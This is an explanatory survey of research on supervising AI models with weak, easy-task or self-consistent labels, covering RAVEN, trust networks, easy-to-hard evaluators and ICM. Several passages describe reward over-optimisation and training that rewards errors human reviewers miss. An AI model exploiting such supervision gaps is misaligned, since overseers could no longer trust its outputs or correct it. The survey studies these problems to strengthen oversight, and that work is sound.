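The warm-up treats agreement between supervisors as a sign that a label is right. Suppose three supervisors each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3% of questions and all three wrong on 2.7%. They therefore agree on 37% of questions, and 93% of those answers are correct. If they all make the same mistakes, they agree on every question, but only 70% of the answers are correct. Three flawless supervisors would also agree on every question, so a developer can't tell from the agreement rate whether supervisors are flawless or share the same mistakes.

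Reweighting the supervisors can't correct a mistake they all make, because the combined label lies between their lowest and highest probabilities. If all three supervisors put the chance of a tumour below 50%, every weighted average is also below 50%.

The theory behind RAVEN avoids this problem by assuming that the supervisors' combined answer usually matches the best supervisor's, and that the best supervisor is more accurate and confident than the others. Under these assumptions, a student that has learned the consensus will tend to favour the best supervisor.

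Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

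Varying only the random seed seems a particularly weak way to get independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly language models' errors were correlated when they judged preference pairs. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main group of ten judges had a correlation of 0.206, so it provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. If RAVEN's three supervisors were that correlated, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent supervisors. These equivalents don't predict how accurate a vote would be.

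*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Even in the more varied ensembles, the models shared errors that averaging didn't remove.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that different seeds may not capture the diversity of human annotators. They also tried image supervisors with different architectures, and others trained on different parts of the source data. RAVEN still beat the alternatives, by 1.8 percentage points of accuracy in the first test and 1.0 in the second.

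The supervisors may also all be poor. In one test, supervisors trained on Indian medical exam questions labelled only 25.7% of American ones correctly. A 70-billion-parameter medical language model trained on their labels scored 27.7% with RAVEN and 27.6% with a single supervisor, compared with 36.4% when trained on gold labels.

When supervisors differed in quality, RAVEN's student usually gave the most weight to the best one. The exceptions, on the wildlife and tissue datasets, came when the supervisors' accuracies varied more, so RAVEN was less reliable in the cases where picking the best supervisor mattered most. On average, though, it slightly outperformed a student trained only on the best supervisor, which a developer couldn't identify without gold labels.

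### From helpfulness to harmlessness

The experiment closest to reward modelling uses Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers talked with a model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful one. Jeon and colleagues trained their supervisors on the helpfulness comparisons, then used them to label harmlessness pairs. The two standards can conflict, since the most useful answer to a question about poisons may also be the most dangerous.

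The supervisors were three reward models with 0.5 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model, trained directly on the labelled pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ordinary DPO only needs to know which response won, so the supervisors' weights don't appear in its loss. Jeon and colleagues therefore changed the loss:

loss = −log σ(β₁ log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − β₂ log(π(r)/π₀(r)))

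Here c is the chosen response and r is the rejected one. π is the probability that the language model now assigns to a response, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. β₁ is the probability that c is better, calculated from the supervisors' weighted scores, and β₂ is 1 − β₁. If c outscores r by 1 point, β₁ is 0.73 and β₂ is 0.27. Ordinary DPO uses the same constant for both.

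GPT-4o then judged which of two responses was more harmless, the trained model's or a comparison response. The win rate is the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's response. A second experiment moved supervisors from comparing summaries to comparing how human-like responses sound.

| Method | Win rate, helpfulness to harmlessness | Win rate, summaries to human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
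| Weak model | 59.82% | 57.50% |
| One supervisor | 61.38% | 67.86% |
| Three supervisors, equal weights | 62.73% | 68.09% |
| Three supervisors, Bayesian method | 61.41% | 68.18% |
| RAVEN | 64.04% | 70.37% |
| Gold labels | 66.98% | 83.00% |

The paper's headline claim of a 33% improvement in preference alignment is a relative gain in performance gap recovered (PGR) over the best alternative. RAVEN's PGR was 58.94% on harmlessness, compared with 40.64% for the best alternative, a relative gain of 45%. On human-likeness it was 50.47%, compared with 41.88%, a relative gain of 21%. The two gains average about 33%. RAVEN's win rates were only 1.3 and 2.2 percentage points higher. The 55% improvement claimed for images likewise amounts to 2.3 percentage points of accuracy.

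The harmlessness test used 1,000 examples, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Every method was tested on the same examples, so the comparison between methods may be more precise than that, but RAVEN's 1.3-point lead is still modest evidence. The other methods also seem to have used ordinary DPO, so some of RAVEN's lead may come from the new loss.

It's hard to tell from this experiment how much the change of standard hurt. With supervisors trained on harmlessness itself, RAVEN's win rate was slightly lower, at 63.60%, but that version trained the student on only a third as many pairs. The paper's table also lists the same 59.82% for the weak model in both versions.

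### Using the source labels to learn when to trust

RAVEN uses the gold source labels only to train its supervisors. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses such labels to train a small network that predicts, from a weak supervisor's internal activations, whether the supervisor has answered a source question correctly. The network then scores the supervisor's answers on the unlabelled target data, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

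In one test, the network learned from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, then selected labels on five other multiple-choice benchmarks. The table compares this method with keeping only the labels on which two independent supervisors agree.

| How the labels were chosen | OLMo2-13B student | Qwen3-14B student |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Two supervisors agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
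| Trust network | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Gold labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Agreement helped one student and slightly hurt the other, while the trust network came close to gold labels for both. The trust network became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Preference pairs would keep the same format, but the standard for judging them would change. A network trained on helpfulness would learn when a supervisor is right about helpfulness, which may be a poor guide to when the supervisor is right about harm.

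Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to estimate the supervisors' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. If the examples come from the unfamiliar data, they can also reveal errors that no supervisor would flag, but this requires someone who can label those examples reliably.

### Limits of refining weak labels

Other methods let the strong model rewrite weak labels. In label refinement, it reads some weakly labelled examples and produces new answers for use as training data. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) ask whether training on these answers can match training on gold labels.

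They treat a strong model's answers as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as different personas, and assume that:

- The prompts have the same distribution in the source and the target.
- For a given concept, the strong model's answers are the same in both. Only the mixture of concepts changes.
- The weak labels on the target have a bias that the strong model doesn't know about.

Under these assumptions, neither training on the weak labels nor refining them generally reaches the right answers, even with unlimited data. Refinement falls short because the strong model has to infer the concept from imperfect examples. The share of concept k in the refined labels is

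Σ (target share of concept j) × (probability of inferring k when the true concept is j)

with the sum running over every concept j. Suppose the target calls only for a polite persona, and the strong model infers this correctly 90% of the time. Then 10% of the refined labels come from other personas, and generating more labels in the same way doesn't change that percentage.

This result doesn't apply directly to RAVEN, which chooses among labels without rewriting them. Most of RAVEN's experiments also change the inputs, which the first assumption rules out. Somerstep and colleagues cite other theories in which weak labels are sufficient, so the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions about the supervisor's errors. If those errors consistently lean in one direction, more labels from the same supervisor won't cancel them.

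Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does reach the right answers in their framework. It identifies the concepts in the strong model's answers and, separately, those in the weak labels, then matches the two sets. It then takes the mixture of concepts from the weak labels and the answers from the strong model. This works only if the concepts are distinct enough to match correctly, and Somerstep and colleagues warn that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

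They tried a simple version by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona from weaker models' answers. Training directly on those answers made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona. Their procedure transferred the persona without reducing accuracy.

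## Labels for easy problems, deployment on hard ones

RAVEN and the trust network are both methods for learning from unreliable labels. A developer could instead use only labels that people can give reliably. People then judge only easy problems, and the developer relies on the resulting reward model for harder ones that nobody has labelled. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation.

Easy-to-hard training can be confused with weak-to-strong training, but the human labels different problems. Suppose a schoolteacher supervises a model that does competition maths. In weak-to-strong training, the teacher marks competition solutions and gets many of them wrong, so the model may learn the teacher's mistakes. In easy-to-hard training, the teacher marks only school problems and gets nearly all of them right. The model has few mistakes to copy, but it gets no direct information about competition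 problems, so its performance on them depends on how well the training carries over.

### Easy questions as training data

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) reported an early, encouraging result in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They compared language models trained on easy questions with the same models trained on hard ones, and tested both on hard questions. The questions covered school science, high school and college STEM subjects, general-knowledge trivia and maths word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six were human measures, such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps, and the seventh was based on how badly smaller models did on each question.

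Their metric is the supervision gap recovered (SGR), with all three accuracies measured on hard questions:

SGR = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

SGR resembles PGR, but its baseline is the untrained strong model's score, whereas PGR uses a weaker supervisor's score. If the strong model scores 50% untrained, 58% after training on easy problems and 60% after training on hard ones, SGR is 8/10, or 80%.

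For Llama-2-70B, SGR was between 70% and 100% on every human measure, usually with only eight or ten examples in the prompt. On the science and STEM questions, hard examples worked no better than easy ones. Hase and colleagues think the model had already learned the material in pretraining, and that a few easy examples were enough to elicit it.

Buying easy labels can even work better than buying hard ones. When hard labels cost twice as much, spending the same money on easy ones gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. If hard labels are also assumed to be wrong twice as often, easy data gave better results on the STEM questions once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, since people who have or are studying for PhDs can get up to 40% of very specialised physics questions wrong.

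The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college STEM questions, SGR was 74% after training on 8th-grade science and 57% after training on 3rd-grade science. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had seen some test questions during pretraining. They trained models to answer questions, so their results don't show whether a reward model would generalize from easy problems to hard ones in the same way.

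### An evaluator trained on easy maths

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which they call evaluators, using MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. Training could use the solutions for levels 1 to 3, which counted as easy, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The solvers and evaluators were versions of Llemma, a maths language model with 7 or 34 billion parameters.

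1. Fine-tune a solver on worked solutions to easy problems.
2. Train an evaluator on solutions to easy problems, labelled right or wrong.
3. Have the solver write many solutions to each new problem, including hard ones, and have the evaluator score them.
4. Use the scores to choose an answer (reranking), or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

An outcome reward model learns from whether each solution's final answer was right, and gives the whole solution one score. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps and scores each step. People labelled the steps in the PRM800K dataset. For the Math-Shepherd dataset, a program estimated the labels by completing the solution many times from each step and counting how often the completions reached the right answer.

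Sun and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying its step scores or taking the lowest one. If four steps score 0.98, 0.98, 0.11 and 0.98, the product is about 0.10 and the minimum is 0.11, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. An outcome label doesn't show which step was bad, and if a later mistake cancels the error, the whole solution is labelled correct.

Sun and colleagues also trained a combined evaluator on both kinds of label. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter versions; guessing would give 50%.

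| Evaluator | Single steps | Final outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 74.4% |

For reranking, the outcome and process evaluators were about equally useful, and the combined evaluator was clearly better than either. The combined evaluator lost this advantage with Math-Shepherd's automatic labels, perhaps because those labels already come from final answers.

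### Reranking worked better than reinforcement learning

The best way to rerank was weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer. One level 5 problem describes a robot that takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and asks for the length of a hallway that it crosses in 90 seconds. The solver answered 36 metres 139 times and the correct 10 metres 99 times, so a majority vote would pick the wrong answer. But the solutions that gave 36 had a total score of 11.3 (about 0.08 each), while those that gave 10 had 23.7 (about 0.24 each), so the weighted vote was right.

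Reranking 1,024 solutions per problem brought the 34-billion-parameter solver to 52.5% on a test of 500 problems from all five levels. A majority vote over 256 solutions from solvers of that size gave 43% to 46%, depending on the training data. Weighted voting had a larger advantage over majority voting on the harder levels. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that evaluators carry over to hard problems better than solvers do. The advantage may be smaller on easy problems partly because majority voting already gets most of them right.

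Picking the single highest-scoring solution (best-of-n) worked less well than weighted voting, and Sun and colleagues suspect over-optimisation. This makes sense, since one solution with an undeserved high score can win best-of-n but can't outvote dozens of others.

With reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter solver reached 34.0% with human supervision only on easy problems, compared with 33.0% for the previous best solver, which had trained on all levels, but most of the improvement came on easy problems. In the table, PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and iterative DPO repeats the direct preference optimisation described earlier on fresh solutions. All the solvers started from the same fine-tuning on easy problems.

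| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO, easy questions, rewards for right answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Iterative DPO, easy questions, with evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Iterative DPO, all questions, with evaluator | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |
| PPO, all questions, with evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

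These percentages fit a test with 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. If that is the split, the best solvers got 42 hard problems right, up from 39 before reinforcement learning, and 128 easy problems right, up from 105. One of the two best solvers never trained on a hard question. When iterative DPO did include hard questions, scored only by the evaluator, the number of hard problems solved fell to 28. The reinforcement learning results are therefore weak evidence that an evaluator trained on easy problems can be used to train a solver for hard ones. The reranking results are better evidence that the evaluator's scores are useful on hard problems.

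Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit from reranking in programming. They trained a 34-billion-parameter outcome evaluator on introductory exercises, then had it choose among 16 programs that a solver wrote for each interview-style problem. The chosen program was fully correct for 10.7% of these problems, compared with 6.0% when the solver wrote only one program. A perfect evaluator would have reached about 18.3%, since the solver wrote no correct program for the rest. On competition problems, the score rose from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, but these are too few successes to mean much.

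### Why an evaluator might carry over better

A solver has to find every step of a solution, and one mistake usually ruins the answer. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves a three-step problem 73% of the time and a ten-step problem only 35% of the time. An evaluator judges steps that someone else has already found. A hard problem may need more steps and a cleverer plan, but many of its steps are ordinary algebra, the kind found in easy problems.

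This could also explain why outcome evaluators still worked on harder problems, even though they were trained without step labels. Sun and colleagues found that their outcome evaluator agreed more with the process evaluator than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. It had apparently learned to recognise sound reasoning, which is easier than working out the answer.

An evaluator also doesn't have to be very accurate to help. In the hallway problem, the evaluator gave some credit to wrong solutions, but less on average than to correct ones. Evaluators trained on standard maths could therefore still be useful on AIME problems, even though they are less accurate there.

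*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support from much harder mathematics. Three models each checked the steps of their own solutions to frontier maths problems, and human annotators decided which steps were correct. On nearly every problem, each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. But this comparison favours checking. If only 20% of the steps in a solution are correct, a model that rejects every step judges 80% of them correctly without understanding the maths. The result also doesn't test whether an evaluator trained on easy problems works on hard ones.

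It's less clear that solvers trained on easy problems do poorly on hard ones. Among the 7-billion-parameter solvers, one fine-tuned only on easy problems solved 14.9% of the hard problems, and one fine-tuned on all levels solved 13.7%. With 34 billion parameters, training on all levels scored up to 3.2 percentage points higher on the whole test than training only on easy problems.

### Ten levels of difficulty instead of two

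In November 2025, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argued that earlier work had probably overestimated this kind of transfer. They measured difficulty by how well thousands of language models had done on each question, using results from a public leaderboard. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = σ(θ − β)

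Here θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0 and a 12% chance with β = 3. Fitting finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results together.

Kordi and colleagues applied this to six datasets, covering school science, maths word problems, competition maths, professional subjects and two kinds of reasoning puzzle. Each dataset had results from 4,354 to 5,870 models. The researchers sorted each dataset's questions by difficulty and split them into ten equal bins. They then fine-tuned a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

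Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. At large gaps, the fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions but much less with those of medium difficulty or above. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. The pattern varied by dataset. There was almost no transfer in school science, while word problems showed a moderate amount for Qwen models but not for Llama models.

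### Do the results conflict?

Kordi and colleagues present their findings as a direct challenge to both 2024 papers, but their experiment doesn't test Sun and colleagues' main claim, which is about evaluators. All seven models in the 2025 experiment were solvers, and Sun and colleagues had already said that solvers trained on easy problems often do badly on hard ones.

The conflict with Hase and colleagues is more substantial, but it is smaller than it looks because the two papers make different comparisons. SGR compares the gain from easy training with the gain from hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compare easy training with no training. Suppose a model scores 80.0% on hard questions untrained, 80.4% after easy training and 80.5% after hard training. Easy training then has a high SGR of 80% but gains only 0.4 points over no training. Kordi and colleagues left out results for training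 and testing on the same bin, so readers cannot calculate SGR for their hardest questions.

The studies also used different models and training methods. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and usually left its weights unchanged. Kordi and colleagues retrained every weight of instruction-tuned models, in some cases on fewer than 100 questions. Instruction-tuned models probably have less ability left to elicit, and narrow retraining may damage what they can already do.

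The measure of difficulty matters too. In most of the six datasets, the new scores had little or no positive correlation with human measures. For answer length, the correlation reached 0.56 in MATH but was −0.28 in MMLU-Pro. Kordi and colleagues think human measures mix easy and hard questions, which would make transfer look better than it is. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues found similar results with their own model-based measure. Human difficulty is also more relevant for deciding which questions people can label. The hardest bin may also contain a disproportionate number of questions with wrong official answers, because nearly every model appears to fail them.

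In all of these papers, solvers benefit less as the difficulty gap between training and test problems widens. Hase and colleagues saw this when they compared 8th-grade with 3rd-grade training data, and results across ten difficulty bins show it in more detail. Finding out whether evaluators are an exception would require training a reward model on each bin and testing it on the others. None of these papers includes that experiment, although the 2026 stress tests in the next section include easy-to-hard methods.

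Transfer can still be strong when easy and hard problems need the same procedure. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained a small model only on sums that it already got right in all eight attempts. Because correctness could no longer distinguish between its solutions, they trained it to favour the correct ones it had written with the least uncertainty. Its accuracy on longer sums with bigger numbers rose from 10.6% to 22.4%, compared with 14.6% when it was trained to imitate its correct solutions. This is close to the best case for easy-to-hard training, because adding a long list of numbers repeats the steps for a short one. On school word problems, the same method raised accuracy by less than 3 points, from 67.8% to 70.5%.

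### When the hard task has no clear answer

Another advantage of maths is that the standard of correctness stays the same as problems get harder. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks where that standard may change. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about plans to have AI agents do the research needed to make later AI systems safe. It presents an argument and reports no experiments.

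Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks do not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photo contains a bus without being able to say exactly how. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement is systematically wrong, as when people decide how much a set of experiments reveals about an AI system's safety.

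Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is the one that matters, from the training proxy, an easier task used for training. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that does well on the proxy has probably learned a lot about how models behave. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent has learned to predict the results of bad tests, and its score won't show this.

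When people can't reliably grade a task, training directly on their approval won't work, because approval doesn't indicate correctness and training favours the errors that reviewers miss. Relying on transfer from a proxy task requires checking that the transfer happened, which also means grading the true task. Sun and colleagues could report accuracy on level 5 problems only because the MATH dataset includes the answers.

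Language models have become good at writing, a fuzzy task, though much of their training has been on checkable tasks. This could be evidence that training on checkable tasks transfers to fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback explains the improvement better, because people can judge writing fairly well, but they don't test this explanation.

Breaking the work into steps, which helps evaluators in maths, may help less here. Experts can disagree even about a single step, such as deciding how relevant one experiment is to a safety claim. The steps also depend on each other. Ten studies that share a mistaken assumption can all support the same wrong conclusion, so an evaluator that judged each study correctly in isolation could still approve an overconfident assessment.

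According to this argument, a developer couldn't tell whether transfer to such tasks had succeeded, which is serious if the first sign of failure is the release of a dangerous system. The argument doesn't prove that transfer will fail. Bowkis and colleagues think the problem could be solved by either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result or better methods for grading the true task.

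### An experiment on fuzzy tasks

In the same month, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reported good results on two fuzzy tasks, writing short stories and planning a first experiment for an alignment research proposal. The second task is close to the work that Bowkis and colleagues discuss.

In both, a stronger language model played the human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 graded stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. The expert wrote a critique and gave a score out of 100. Because expert time is supposed to be scarce, most of the reward came from a proxy built from the same weak model that was being trained. The procedure repeats three steps:

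1. Train the weak model against the proxy.
2. Collect new critiques from the expert on what the weak model now writes.
3. Update the proxy with these critiques, and continue training.

Some versions updated the proxy once the expert's score began to fall, and others updated it at fixed intervals.

Ye and Benton report results as performance gap recovered (PGR), where 0% is the model's performance before training and 100% is its performance after training with the expert scoring every response (full supervision). The table also shows how many times fewer expert judgements each method needed than full supervision.

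| Source of the reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model using the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Weak model using rubrics based on expert critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Weak model fine-tuned on the expert's written gradings | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

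For the research plans, rubrics gave no improvement over the plain grading instructions. Fine-tuning worked well on both tasks, but it needed the written critiques. In the story task, a proxy trained only on the expert's scores was over-optimised within 200 training steps of every update.

Fresh critiques also helped. Ye and Benton reran the story training from the start with proxies saved at different stages. Proxies updated on later stories could recover the full gain, but a proxy trained only on the original model's stories could not. This fits Gao and colleagues' prediction that relabelling would help.

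These results don't answer Bowkis and colleagues, because the expert graded examples of the target task throughout. Ye and Benton say they are studying cases where experts can judge well but can't judge enough examples, so they address a shortage of expert labels rather than the absence of anyone able to give them. The experiment also treats the expert's score as correct by definition, so if Claude Opus 4.5 consistently overrates a certain kind of bad research plan, a proxy that learns to do the same is scored as correct. The experiment covers only two tasks, with one or two training runs per method.

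Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. People know the results but the model doesn't, so researchers could train an agent on various proxies and measure which ones improve its judgement on the real projects. For the research plans, this would replace Claude's opinion of an experiment with the experiment's actual result.

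## Labels inferred from a model's own consistency

Unsupervised elicitation searches for a set of labels that is coherent according to a pretrained model. A developer can then train a reward model on those labels. Like weak-to-strong training, the method draws on knowledge already in the pretrained model. It does not need the trusted labels for easy problems that easy-to-hard training requires, or the expert who can grade the target task that Ye and Benton's method requires.

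### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced an early version called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns a yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and runs both through a language model. A small classifier, called a probe, reads the model's internal activations and gives each statement a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No", training minimises

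(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that makes the first term zero by outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across five language models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that neither answer was favoured, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on gold labels averaged 83.7%. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used gold labels to choose the reading that gave the higher accuracy.

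Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is not specific to truth. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain an even number of letters. If it gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, its loss is zero, the lowest possible.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not which probe training tends to find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy at detecting positive reviews fell to chance, and many of its runs separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, and CCS learned to predict her opinion. A standard statistical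 method that finds the direction in which activations vary most made similar predictions without using a consistency rule. CCS therefore seems to find the most prominent difference in the activations, which is sometimes whether a statement is true.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to get around this problem with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which scores a whole set of labels at once:

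score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To calculate mutual predictability, ICM hides one label, shows the pretrained model all the other examples with their labels, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the results. A high total means that the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model recognises. Labels that are all "true" would also be easy to predict, so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a maths problem as right, or response A as both better and worse than response B. The constant α starts at 50.

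Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four statements, roughly as follows:

1. Lying is less harmful than honesty.
2. Honesty is less harmful than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is less harmful than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is less harmful than cheating on software tests.

There are 16 ways to label them true or false, four of which contain no contradictions. The table gives scores for three of those four and for the all-true labelling, using invented probabilities and α = 50. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

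| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.95 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.80 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All true | 0.97 | 4 | −10.1 |

The first score is 50 × 4 × log 0.95. The correct labelling beats its mirror image in the second row only because the model finds it more natural to call honesty harmless. Both are equally consistent. Calling everything true narrowly beats the correct labelling here, since contradictions cost little when α is 50. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so ICM repairs them directly as it searches:

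1. Give eight random examples random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, preferably an unlabelled one with a logical connection to a labelled one. The search can also return to an example it has already labelled.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
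5. Keep the new set of labels if the overall score has risen. If it has fallen by Δ, keep the set with probability e^(−Δ/T), and otherwise go back to the old one.

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls during the search. The search accepts a change that lowers the score by 2 82% of the time at T = 10 but 14% of the time at T = 1. Accepting some of these changes early helps the search escape a poor starting point. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

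### Results against gold and human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on ICM's labels for three tasks. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model decides whether a solution is correct. In TruthfulQA it decides whether an answer is true, and in Alpaca it decides which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. The last row shows a CCS probe without fine-tuning.

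| Source of the labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| One crowdworker per pair | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| CCS | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on two tasks. On the third, where the test labels were majority votes of four people, it beat crowdworkers by 2.5 points on 933 test pairs. That lead is modest, but impressive for a method that used no preference labels. When asked which of two blog posts a man wrote, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. A model trained on ICM's labels was right 79.7% of the time, close to the 80.5% for one trained on gold labels.

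ICM's elaborate search may add little on these datasets. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) later tested simpler methods. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many gold-labelled ones, because examples make the task clearer even when their labels are meaningless. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the next, closed 83–100% of the gap when it also removed contradictions.

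The TruthfulQA result also depends on information from gold labels. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, ICM's consistency rule for this dataset required answers with the same gold label to receive the same predicted label. For a question about the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government, the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same gold label. If a model marks London as wrong, the rule gives the other three answers the same label without the model having to judge them.

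When they increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on gold labels gained roughly 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. They suggest that this much gold-labelled data teaches the model something new, which elicitation can't do. They didn't test ICM at this size. When they tried to reproduce ICM's Alpaca result on a batch of 256 examples, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the batch ended, and a developer without gold labels wouldn't have known to stop at 75%.

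### A reward model and an assistant without human labels

The original paper, from June 2025, and a later revision describe different experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. In the original, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 6,000 preference pairs from the data used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a reward model on these pairs, used it to label the rest of the nearly 400,000 pairs, and trained a final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. They then trained an assistant against each of these two reward models. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with the other, but both were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training.

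The revision used Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, and the reward model trained on human labels was better on average. It reached 66% accuracy on two difficult parts of RewardBench where most of the other reward models were close to chance. The assistants trained against the two reward models were about equal overall, but the one trained against the unsupervised reward model was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. In both versions the judge was another Anthropic reward model, so the comparison can't reveal any wrong answers that both the judge and the unsupervised reward model favour.

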